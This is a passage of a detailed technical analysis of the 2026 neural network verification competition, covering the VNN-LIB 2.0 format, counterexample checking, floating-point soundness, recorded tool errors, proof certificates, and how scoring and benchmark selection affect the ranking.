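A query cannot express "the network is wrong for fewer than 1% of inputs". A single counterexample makes the query sat, and the result does not show whether there are others. Users also cannot ask for a number, such as the largest radius at which a classifier stays robust, but they can approximate that radius by testing different values in separate queries.

#### Sines, exponentials and slopes

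VNN-LIB's arithmetic operations produce only polynomials, so a specification that needs a sine has to get it from a network. In version 2.0, an ONNX file containing only a sine operation can be declared as an additional network, which avoids modifying the deployed one, though the verifier must still be able to bound a sine.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also cannot express derivatives, but two copies of a network can sometimes replace them. To show that a score never rises by more than L per unit of income, an author can ask the verifier to look for two applicants who differ only in income and whose scores differ by more than L times that difference. This method fails when a property combines the slope at a point with other values at the same point, as Lyapunov stability in continuous time does. The rate at which the Lyapunov function changes is its slope multiplied by the system's velocity, and it must be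 negative in every state except the target. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark avoids derivatives by working in time steps.

#### Concepts and datasets

A query contains only numbers, so it cannot directly express "every image that shows a pedestrian". It can describe regions around photographs known to show pedestrians, but this leaves out all other pictures of them. It can also declare a second network that recognises pedestrians, but the proof then covers whatever that network recognises, including its mistakes. As in version 1.0, a file also cannot refer to a dataset.

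### Following a controller for several steps

Several copies of a network can also represent one controller at successive moments. The query below illustrates this using the grammar of Roy and colleagues, who do not give such a query.

A car is 80 to 100 metres from an obstacle and drives at 20 to 25 metres per second. Once a second, a neural network reads the distance d and the speed v and chooses an acceleration u, which is negative for braking. Air resistance slows the car by a further 0.001v². In a simplified model with steps of one second, the next state is:

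- d′ = d − v
- v′ = v + u − 0.001v²

The property is that after two seconds the car drives no faster than 15 metres per second. The query needs two copies of the controller:

```
(declare-network c0
  (declare-input S0 real [2])
  (declare-output U0 real [1]))

(declare-network c1
  (equal-to c0)
  (declare-input S1 real [2])
  (declare-output U1 real [1]))

; initial distance and speed
(assert (and (>= S0[0] 80.0) (<= S0[0] 100.0)))
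(assert (and (>= S0[1] 20.0) (<= S0[1] 25.0)))

; state after one second
(assert (== S1[0] (- S0[0] S0[1])))
(assert (== S1[1] (- (+ S0[1] U0[0]) (* 0.001 S0[1] S0[1]))))

; forbidden: faster than 15 after two seconds
(assert (> (- (+ S1[1] U1[0]) (* 0.001 S1[1] S1[1])) 15.0))
```

The two equalities require the second copy to receive the state that the first copy's decision produces. A controller that always braked at 5 metres per second squared would slow the car from 25 to 19.4 and then to 14.0 metres per second. Lower starting speeds give lower final speeds, so the query would be unsat for that controller.

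To cover k seconds, the author declares k copies of the controller and adds two equalities for each step after the first. The controller's ONNX file does not change, and an engineer can check the physics in the property file. The computation needed for verification may grow quickly, however. If the controller has n ReLU neurons, the query has kn, and the squared speed makes the problem nonlinear even after every neuron is fixed as active or inactive.

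The equations of motion have to be polynomials, unless the author moves them into another network. A pendulum's equations, for example, contain a sine. The plants in ARCH-COMP follow differential equations, and their exact state after a control step is often not a polynomial in the earlier state. In those cases, the query would be about an approximation. With floating-point types, rounding may also leave no number that satisfies an exact equality, so an author would probably have to replace each equality with a narrow range.

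A file contains a finite number of declarations, so a query can cover only a finite number of steps, k. Proving a property for all future time requires an argument outside the file, such as induction from one-step forward invariance to safety at every later step.

### The four benchmarks that need version 2.0

Ladner and colleagues give results but no descriptions for the four benchmarks available only in version 2.0, so we have to guess from their names which features they use. Isomorphic ACAS Xu presumably uses `isomorphic-to`, and Monotonic ACAS Xu presumably uses two copies of a network with ordered inputs. The other two names suggest conditions that multiply variables, for Adaptive Cruise Control Non-Linear, and a network with several kinds of input, for Smart Turn Multimodal.

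Each benchmark has 50 instances, and the time limits average about 100 seconds. Six of the thirteen tools solved instances in at least one benchmark. Each table cell gives the number of properties proved, followed by the number of counterexamples found.

| Benchmark | Networks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Cruise Control Non-Linear | 1 | 34 / 16 | 32 / 17 | 32 / 17 | – | 18 / 1 | 23 / 16 |
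| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 46 / 4 | 34 / 4 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 4 | – | – |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 31 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 47 | 0 / 50 | – |
| Smart Turn Multimodal | 1 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | – | – | – | – |

Isomorphic ACAS Xu is the most informative of the four about how well the tools can prove such properties. α,β-CROWN solved every instance, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for four. PyRAT proved six more properties than Vibecheck but found none of the counterexamples. PyRAT's team attributes its handling of the new properties to relational zonotopes, which are sets that record how values depend on one another. The two-copy example above shows why tracking these dependencies helps.

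On the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN also answered all 50 instances. It reported 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17. At least one instance that α,β-CROWN reported as proved must therefore have a reported counterexample, and the two answers cannot both be right. Yet none of the tools received a penalty. This is possible because, under the competition's rules, a counterexample that meets the output conditions only within a small tolerance earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof. The next section discusses this rule.

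#### When every property fails

In the other two benchmarks, all 50 properties are false. These benchmarks can test whether a tool reads the new constructs correctly, runs the networks and finds counterexamples, but not whether it can prove a property of this kind. They can also expose unsound tools, because any reported proof must be wrong and another tool's counterexample will reveal it. No tool reported such a proof here.

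The five tools that solved any of Monotonic ACAS Xu scored about the same, with four at 100 points and CORA at 94. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved any of Smart Turn Multimodal. Both found all 50 counterexamples, so the other tools may have had trouble loading the network or the property rather than searching for counterexamples.

The results also reveal little about the networks. If Monotonic ACAS Xu does require plain monotonicity, one pair of inputs for which a score moves slightly in the wrong direction is enough to violate a property. The training of the ACAS Xu networks would not prevent such small irregularities. An engineer would want to know how large the violations are and whether they ever change the advice. Proposers could learn more by permitting a small violation or shrinking the input regions until some of the properties hold. The tools would then have true properties to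 prove, and the point at which they begin to hold would indicate how irregular the networks are.

### Adoption by tools

Ladner and colleagues describe version 2.0 as widely adopted. But in the regular track, tools could read the version 1.0 file instead if the version 2.0 file used a construct they did not support, so success there is weak evidence that a tool handles version 2.0. Success on the four benchmarks that had no version 1.0 files is better evidence.

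Support for version 2.0 was uneven, according to the tools' own descriptions. PyRAT's team added support for multiple inputs, multiple networks and more complex properties. SobolBox accepted only version 1.0 specifications. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, had its own version 2.0 parser, but the parser could not yet read strict inequalities such as `<`.

Ready-made parsers should reduce such gaps. Daggitt's announcement lists libraries for C++, Python, Julia and Agda that read a file and check its types. In the team's tests, the parsers were 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. Daggitt also planned for a team of students to offer to upgrade existing tools.

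Verifiers do not have to support all of VNN-LIB 2.0. The standard defines named subsets of the language, as SMT-LIB does, and a common set of commands for starting a verifier and checking what it supports. A tool can report, for example, that it accepts only queries about a single network. Tool authors can therefore adopt the new syntax without handling hidden variables or products of variables. But a user who knows only that a tool supports VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot tell whether it can answer a question about two networks.

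### Proposed extensions

The developers invited comments on a draft in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, and Roy and colleagues report later proposals for further features. One is support for network derivatives, which would let the format express properties such as Lyapunov stability in continuous time. Another is a standard format for proof certificates, so that a separate program could check an unsat verdict. Neither would add a second quantifier, probabilities or unbounded time.

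The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 for the 2027 competition and use its standard commands to run the tools. A tool that could not read part of a property would then no longer be able to fall back on the older files.

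## How far a competition verdict can be trusted

Most competition instances have no known answer. The organisers learn whether a property holds only from the competing tools, so they need a rule for disagreements. Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a counterexample, as Kaulen and colleagues did in 2025. If the counterexample passes a check, sat is correct and every tool that reported unsat is wrong. If it fails, the tool that submitted it is wrong.

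A tool can report unsat, meaning it claims to have proved the property, without supplying evidence. The claim stands unless another tool submits a valid counterexample for the same instance. An unsat result is therefore good evidence that the property holds if several strong tools worked on the instance, but weak evidence if only one tool gave an answer.

### How the organisers check a counterexample

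A tool that reports sat writes the counterexample input to a file, and the organisers run the network on that input with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. The file should also list the resulting outputs, but the organisers ignore these because some tools omitted them or listed values that ONNX Runtime did not reproduce.

The check is simple unless the output is very close to the limit. Suppose a query asks for an input that makes y at most 0, and the smallest value y can take is 0.00005. No such input exists, so the query is unsat and the property holds. But if the checker tolerates an error of 0.0001, the input with y = 0.00005 passes as a counterexample and the query becomes sat. Earlier editions allowed such a fixed tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct.

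Removing the tolerance altogether would cause the opposite problem, penalizing tools for counterexamples that may be mathematically valid. A verifier might compute y = −0.00001 for an input while ONNX Runtime computes 0.00001, because the two programs add the same numbers in different orders.

The 2026 rule is a compromise. The input must satisfy the input condition exactly, and the organisers then sort counterexamples by the output that ONNX Runtime computes. For the query above, the rule works like this:

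| Computed y | Tool that reported sat | Tools that reported unsat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | full points | penalty |
| above 0, up to 0.0001 | full points | no penalty |
| above 0.0001 | penalty | no penalty |

In the middle row, contradictory answers can both earn full points. This would explain the conflict on the new cruise-control benchmark, where Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. If any of these counterexamples had been exact, α,β-CROWN would have received a penalty, and it received none. If the organisers applied their rule correctly, the disputed counterexamples were within the tolerance. The totals do not show which instances were disputed or which answer is right.

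Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is imperfect. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not the exact mathematical value either. The organisers fixed the software versions to make the check reproducible, but a counterexample very close to the limit might be classified differently with another version or processor.

The tolerance is also absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 0.001 does not change its answers, but an input that missed the limit by 0.05 now misses it by only 0.00005. The same input would therefore earn a penalty on the original network and full points on the rescaled one.

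### When a correct proof fails on a computer

Rounding also affects proofs. Trained networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, whereas many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. A small artificial network shows what can go wrong:

- h = max(0, x + 100,000,000)
- y = h − 100,000,000

Suppose x lies between 1 and 2, and the property to prove is that y is greater than 0.5. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so the property holds and a verifier can easily prove it. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again after rounding, and the network returns 0 for every allowed input.

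Under the competition's rules, another tool could submit x = 1 as a counterexample. ONNX Runtime would compute y = 0, and the organisers would penalise the verifier whose proof was mathematically correct. The check tests the network as ONNX Runtime executes it, which may differ from the function the verifier reasoned about. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB at least lets an author specify which of the two is meant.

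Ordinary networks do not contain such extreme weights, but rounding can still invalidate proofs about them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about already trained networks. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier must account for rounding in the network and in its own calculations.

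The verifier's own rounding matters because branch and bound closes a branch as soon as the computed bound is on the right side of the limit. Clearing the limit by 0.0000001 is enough, although the rounding error may be larger than that. Such a calculation is not a rigorous proof. Its verdict is still correct if the property holds by a wide margin, but may be wrong if the margin is tiny.

One remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, h would then lie between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and y between 0 and 8. The range for y includes the 0 that the computer returns, so the verifier would correctly report no proof. Rounding this way loosens the bounds. The verifier must also allow for the different orders in which a program might add the terms of a long sum.

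PyRAT's developers claim this kind of floating-point soundness. In 2025 they made the claim without restriction and ran the tool on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 they limited the claim to calculations on the CPU and chose a machine with a graphics processor, so the guarantee may not cover all of PyRAT's proofs from that year. α,β-CROWN's team says that the tool uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but makes no similar claim about rounding.

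### Logic puzzles written as networks

Verifiers can contain bugs, so Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark to test them on instances whose answers he knew in advance. He generated 100 random logic formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a network.

Each formula has between 2 and 100 variables, which can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A solution has to satisfy every clause. Write a, b and c for the values of the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron can check this clause:

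*max(0, b − a − c)*

The neuron for the clause "A or not B or C" outputs 1 if A is false, B is true and C is false, which is the only way to break the clause, and 0 otherwise. The network's first output, y1, can be 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so y1 reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, however, and this would make the puzzle trivial. If every variable is 0.5, all the clause neurons return 0, even for a formula without a solution. The network therefore needs a second output, y2, that detects such values. It can add up the smaller of x and 1 − x for every variable x, which gives 0 only if all the variables are exactly 0 or 1. Two ReLU neurons per variable are enough for this:

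*smaller of x and 1 − x = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)*

The query requires an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, and it is sat exactly when the formula has a solution. For a formula with c clauses and v variables, this construction uses c + 2v neurons, the same number as Manino's, although his may differ in detail.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. The organisers recorded 57 errors by other tools: 42 by Agate, 14 by SuperSimple and one by CORA. All of them concern formulas that have a solution.

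These formulas are sensitive to rounding because every counterexample has a y2 of exactly 0. If rounding raised a verifier's lower bound on y2 to 0.0000001, the verifier would rule out every counterexample and report a false proof. Attacks follow gradients and may end at 0.999 instead of 1. Either problem could explain SuperSimple's errors, but the published results do not show whether it reported false proofs or submitted invalid counterexamples.

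### Hidden counterexamples

On most instances with a counterexample, the competition does not test the part of a verifier that produces proofs. The verifier starts with an attack, finds the counterexample and stops, so a bug in its bounds cannot cause a false proof there. If the attack fails, the verifier relies on its bounds, but then usually nobody knows the right answer.

SoundnessBench addresses this gap with hidden counterexamples. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) insert counterexamples and train the network to hide them from attacks. A tool with sound bounds will find the counterexample by other means or give up, while a tool with faulty bounds may report a proof. Their tests revealed bugs in state-of-the-art verifiers.

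The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition version. In 2026 it had 60 instances across two networks. Both networks use standard layers that most verifiers support, so a tool's failure is unlikely to come from an unusual operation. Some instances have no hidden counterexample, so a tool cannot do well by never reporting a proof.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
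| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The counterexamples were well hidden. SuperSimple's standard attack found none of them, although it found every counterexample that α,β-CROWN found in safeNLP. The five tools that each proved 14 properties all proved the same ones.

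All eight of NeuralSAT's errors were on instances for which α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample. For two of these instances, no other tool found one. If NeuralSAT's answers on those two were false proofs, they would have gone unnoticed without α,β-CROWN.

α,β-CROWN's own error was of a less serious kind. It was the only tool to answer the instance in question, so no other tool can have refuted a proof. The organisers must have rejected a counterexample that α,β-CROWN submitted. This was also its only error in the regular track, where it reported 1,982 proofs.

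The same instance probably contains a hidden counterexample that no tool found. The organisers would have awarded full points to a tool that reported the instance as proved, because they do not yet score tools against known answers. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore doing so.

### The errors recorded in 2026

The organisers recorded 1,135 errors in the regular track. Five tools had none: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. The other eight had the following:

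| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 2 on MalBeWare, 1 each on ACAS Xu and cersyve |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on Dist Shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

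These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. A false proof could lead an engineer to deploy an unsafe network, while an invalid counterexample wastes some of the engineer's time, but they can detect it by running the network once.

Agate accounts for 84% of the errors. Its author, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output made them invalid, and that he has since fixed it. The results fit this explanation well. Agate submitted no valid counterexamples in any benchmark, and its 661 errors on safeNLP almost match the 662 counterexamples that exist there.

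The bug may not explain all of Agate's errors. At least 14 of them concern properties that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. On NN4Sys, for example, α,β-CROWN proved every property, but Agate received a penalty for one. If that proof is correct, Agate reported a counterexample where none exists. Shriver says only that the bug contributed to the poor result.

NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP have no published explanation. The organisers accepted its proofs for 390 of the 418 properties that hold, so at most 28 of the errors can concern properties that hold. At least 58 must therefore concern properties that fail. For each of those, NeuralSAT either wrongly reported that the property holds, or correctly reported that it fails but submitted an invalid counterexample.

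The new rule for inputs may have played a part. If a tool rounds an input when writing it to the file, the written value can lie just outside the allowed range. Earlier editions could accept such a value within their tolerance, but the 2026 check does not. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so it may not have been adapted to the stricter check. Such rounding errors would not make NeuralSAT's proofs unsound, but the published totals are not detailed enough to confirm that rounding played a part.

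### Proofs that no other tool confirmed

The error counts include only the mistakes that the competition caught. An answer can earn full marks without being a proof. For example, SobolBox bases its unsat answers on sampling and optimisation, yet it received the top score on LinearizeNN, with 59 unsat answers, and on TLL Verify Bench, with 20.

As far as anyone can tell, the 204 unsat answers that the organisers accepted from SobolBox across the regular track were correct. The reason to believe them is that other tools proved at least 203 of the same properties. On cGAN, SobolBox found ten of the twelve known counterexamples but wrongly answered unsat on the other two instances, probably because its search missed the violation. If no other tool had found those two counterexamples, the results would have listed the properties as verified.

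Tools other than SobolBox may also return unsat answers that are not proofs. NNV and the related tool n2v each include a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses sampled outputs. NNV's method scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The result tables put all unsat answers in one column, whatever method produced them.

#### ACT and the vision transformers

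The most doubtful result of 2026 is ACT's perfect score on the vision-transformer benchmark. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proving all 200 properties, including up to 77 that no other tool could prove. The organisers' table of individual instances nevertheless lists all 200 as unsat.

Several details make the result hard to believe. ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on every instance, however hard it was for other tools. α,β-CROWN took more than a minute on some instances and ran out of time on others. The proposers had also removed the properties that simple linear bounds could prove. ACT did not perform as well elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

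On Dist Shift, the benchmark of distorted digits, 64 properties hold and eight fail. ACT earned points for all 64 that hold, found a counterexample for one of the eight, and answered the other seven incorrectly. A tool that reported unsat whenever its attack failed would produce the same result. On the transformers, such a tool would answer unsat 200 times without penalty, because the proposers had filtered out the images with known counterexamples.

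This doesn't prove that ACT's answers are wrong. The attack used for filtering ran 1,000 times per image and found no counterexamples, so many of the 77 properties may well hold. But the competition was unlikely to expose an error here. For the same reason, the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

ACT can look for such errors by running the network on sampled inputs and checking whether the values inside it lie within the computed bounds. A single value outside its bounds reveals a bug, even if the property has no counterexample. Organisers could apply the same test to any tool that made its bounds available. It would not catch every mistake, but it would work on benchmarks without known counterexamples.

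#### Agreement between tools

Agreement between tools is better evidence when they were developed independently. SuperSimple takes its bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on, so a bug there could affect both. NNV and n2v come from the same research group, as do nnenum and Vibecheck.

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and call it "vibe-coded". It took second place in the regular track without a recorded error, and its agreement with α,β-CROWN on thousands of instances is good evidence that both tools are reliable. But α,β-CROWN also proved properties that no other tool proved, such as two of the very large image network VGGNet16, which took more than 17 minutes each. For these results, users have to rely on α,β-CROWN's general record.

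### What a proof certificate would add

A verifier could remove much of this uncertainty by saving a proof certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check.

The report's first worked example, in which the distance y between two inputs must not exceed 1.5, shows what it would contain. In the first of the two cases, y = x1 − x2, so a violation would require:

*x1 − x2 > 1.5*

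Adding the input constraints x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives x1 − x2 ≤ 1, which contradicts the violation. The certificate only has to state which inequalities to add and the multiplier for each, here 1 and 1. The second case works the same way with the inputs swapped. The checker repeats the additions and confirms that the two cases cover every input. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the split or the multipliers.

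This works for ReLU networks in general, because each fully split case consists of linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, if such inequalities have no solution, multiplying them by suitable constants and adding them produces a contradiction. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used this in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* to add certificates to the verifier Marabou. On the collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced certificates in almost all cases with little extra running time.

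The storage needed grows with the number of cases. If each of the 300 neurons in a collision-avoidance network contributes three or four inequalities, one case needs about 1,000 multipliers, or 8 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. A search that ended with a million cases would produce about 8 gigabytes for a single property. Image networks would need more per case because they have many more neurons.

A certificate can be much smaller if it records only how the verifier split the query into cases. The checker must then prove that no case contains a violation, which takes more computation. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2026) proposes such a format, which records the tree of active and inactive neurons and is meant to work with different verifiers.

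Certificates would be harder to introduce for some of the competition's other networks. Transformers and power-grid models contain exponentials, sines and products, so the checker would also need trustworthy bounds for these functions. The fastest tools compute their bounds on graphics processors with rounded numbers, and a contradiction that holds only because of rounding would fail in an exact checker. The verifier would then have to keep splitting until the margin was large enough.

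A certificate also needs an exact statement of what it proves. Roy and colleagues note that VNN-LIB 1.0's lack of semantics hindered the development of certificates, and version 2.0 supplies the semantics. But a certificate based on exact real arithmetic would still be valid for the network with the constant 100,000,000, even though that network returns 0 on a computer. To cover the network as deployed, the certificate would have to include the rounding error of every operation.

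## How benchmark selection and scoring define progress

VNN-COMP's final ranking orders tools by their total scores. A team can raise its total by proving more properties, supporting more kinds of network, or avoiding a handful of errors. How much each of these counts depends on the scoring rules and on which benchmarks the organisers include. Winners may also receive cash prizes, which VNN-COMP asks sponsors on its website to support.

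### What an answer is worth

Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct sat or unsat answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. One error therefore cancels 15 correct answers. If a tool is right with probability p, answering pays off only when:

*10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > 0.9375*

For an unsat answer, p is effectively the chance that no other tool refutes it, so an answer without a proof can still be worth submitting.

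The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100:

*benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points ÷ best tool's points)*

A negative result counts as 0, and the final total is the sum over all benchmarks. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, whether it has 12 instances, like cersyve (safety certificates for controllers), or 1,080, like safeNLP (sentence classifiers). Suppose two tools make no errors and solve the following:

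| | cersyve | safeNLP | Instances solved | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 12 of 12 | 540 of 1,080 | 552 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Tool B | 6 of 12 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,086 | 50 + 100 = 150 |

The tools tie, although B solves almost twice as many instances. One cersyve instance is worth as much as 90 safeNLP instances. The same calculation for some other benchmarks, using the best result of 2026, gives:

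| Benchmark | Instances | Best tool's points | Value of a correct answer | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 12 | 120 | 8.3 | everything earned there |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 180 | 5.6 | 83 |
| cGAN | 21 | 200 | 5.0 | 75 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | 45 | 360 | 2.8 | 42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 10,800 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

Weighting benchmarks equally stops one large benchmark from deciding the competition, but it lets a few instances in a small benchmark have a large effect on the result. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples on the traffic-sign networks and Vibecheck found 22. The 14 extra were worth 38.9 points, more than half of the gap.

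The weighting also favours tools that cover many benchmarks. Bright solved 2,048 instances, more than NNV (1,991) or CORA (1,776), but ranked below both because it supports fewer types of network. The effect on the overall ranking was small, since the first four places and the last three would have been the same if the organisers had counted solved instances instead.

#### How errors moved the ranking

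NeuralSAT finished fourth with 1,725.5 points, behind PyRAT, which had 1,813.6. On safeNLP it gave 963 correct answers, worth 89.2 points, but 86 errors reduced its score there to 0. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have reached 1,814.7 points and taken third place by about one point.

Because a benchmark score cannot go below 0, the penalty deters the first few errors much more than later ones. Agate gave 162 correct answers on safeNLP, so 11 errors would have been enough to bring its score to 0. Its other 650 errors did not lower its score further.

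Scaling also makes each tool's score depend on the others' answers. ACT reported 200 proofs on the vision transformers, probably not all of them real, and that count set the 100-point mark for the benchmark. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs therefore got 61.5 points instead of 100. Without ACT's result, α,β-CROWN would have gained 38.5 points and Vibecheck 34.7, so the doubtful result hardly affected the contest for first place. It did raise ACT's total, since 100 of its 650 points came from this benchmark.

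### Two rankings from the same answers

In 2025 the organisers calculated the results twice. They had found counterexamples that violated a property on a team's hardware but, because of rounding, not on their own. Kaulen and colleagues report one ranking that accepts only counterexamples confirmed exactly and another that allows a deviation of 0.000001:

| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
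| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 |

With the tolerance, NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking. The extra counterexamples contradicted unsat answers that had been accepted under the exact check. NNV's accepted unsat answers fell from 747 to 728, while nnenum kept all 810. The change in 19 answers, out of more than a thousand, lowered NNV's score by 99 points, because each one lost its 10 points and probably incurred the 150-point penalty as well.

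α,β-CROWN gained 33 points without any change in its own counts. Another tool must have had the best score on at least one benchmark under the exact check and lost it under the tolerance. The organisers used the exact check for the official placings, and in 2026 they adopted the compromise described in the previous section.

### Time limits instead of a speed bonus

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP also rewarded speed, but since 2025 every correct answer within the time limit has earned the same number of points. On the first collision-avoidance instance of 2026, nnenum needed about 1 second and NNV about 98, and both earned 10 points. Speed now affects a tool's score only when the tool would otherwise run out of time, though Ladner and colleagues still describe the competition's goal as comparing tools "in terms of scalability and speed".

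This makes the time limits more important. With a nominal budget of six hours per benchmark, a proposer can include six instances with one-hour limits or 360 with one-minute limits. Most choose short limits, and the average in the regular track is 141 seconds. According to the CORA benchmark's proposers, verifying a single instance can take several days. A method that became ten times faster on such problems but still needed hours would gain no points.

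The budget also restricts benchmark proposers. Konstantin Kaulen had tested his networks trained for provable robustness with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. His 60 competition instances would have needed almost 17 hours in total at that setting, so he had to lower the limit.

The budget exists because computing costs money. If all thirteen tools had run every instance of both tracks to its time limit, the 2026 evaluation would have taken about 1,900 machine hours, or 80 days on one machine. The organisers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers first, which saves the competition money.

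### What the vote decides

A benchmark needs the votes of half the teams to enter the regular track, and teams have an incentive to vote for benchmarks that their own tools can handle. This would favour common network types and well-known properties.

The 2026 selection only partly fits this expectation. Only α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT scored any points on the traffic-sign networks. A benchmark needed votes from at least six of the eleven teams, so at least three teams must have voted for this one and then scored nothing on it. Only four tools scored on the drone-stability benchmark LSNC-ReLU and on the large image network VGGNet16. On the other hand, the four benchmarks that require VNN-LIB 2.0 all ended up in the extended track, and many tools could not solve any of them.

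The selection can decide who wins. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025. In 2026 the teams promoted seven more from the extended track and added Kaulen's new one. The following totals use only the results of 2026:

| Benchmarks counted | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 from the regular track of 2025 | 1,582 | 1,592 |
| Those 16 and the seven promoted ones | 2,244 | 2,192 |
| All 24 | 2,344 | 2,279 |

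On the old selection, Vibecheck would have won by about ten points, but that lead depends on one counterexample that α,β-CROWN submitted and the organisers rejected on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. If α,β-CROWN had returned "unknown" instead, it would have led on the old selection too, by about 17 points. The two tools are so close that their order is weak evidence of which is the better verifier.

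### Entrants who write the test

By the proposers' own descriptions, the α,β-CROWN team proposed six of the 24 regular benchmarks and helped to propose a seventh, NN4Sys. Other entrants of 2026 proposed six more:

- Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook, which entered Vibecheck and nnenum, proposed cGAN, LinearizeNN and VGGNet16.
- The CORA team proposed the benchmark of that name.
- ThanhVu Nguyen, of the NeuralSAT team, proposed Relusplitter with Linhan Li.
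- Kaulen, who entered SuperSimple, proposed Challenging Certified Training.

So competitors proposed the benchmarks behind more than half of the main ranking. This can affect the results even if nobody cheats, because researchers naturally propose the problems they work on, and their tools usually handle these well.

The results of 2026 allow a rough test. The table gives the average benchmark score of the top four tools, grouped by who proposed the benchmark:

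| Proposed by | Benchmarks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN team | 7 | 92 | 92 | 54 | 50 |
| Other entrants | 6 | 100 | 96 | 83 | 84 |
| Others, or no proposer named | 11 | 100 | 96 | 85 | 79 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score on all 17 benchmarks that its team did not propose. On its own team's seven, Vibecheck scored slightly more in total, 646 points to 644. The winner therefore owes its lead over Vibecheck entirely to other people's benchmarks. It even lost points on SoundnessBench, which its own team proposed.

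The comparison with PyRAT and NeuralSAT looks different. α,β-CROWN led PyRAT by an average of 38 points on its own team's benchmarks and 16 on the rest. Home advantage could explain the gap. For example, the team trained several of these networks with the same kind of bounds that its verifier uses. The team's benchmarks may also be harder, since they include transformers, large residual networks and hidden counterexamples, and a strong tool gains most on hard problems. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but α,β-CROWN would have beaten PyRAT and NeuralSAT under either one.

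Other entrants gained little from writing benchmarks. The CORA tool came eighth on the CORA benchmark. NeuralSAT solved 108 of the 120 Relusplitter instances, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them. SuperSimple solved 11 of the 60 instances that Kaulen proposed.

The competition is open to anyone, so an outsider who thinks the selection is one-sided can propose a benchmark. But writing one takes a lot of work, and the people most willing to do it are often those who build verifiers.

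### How proposers filter the instances

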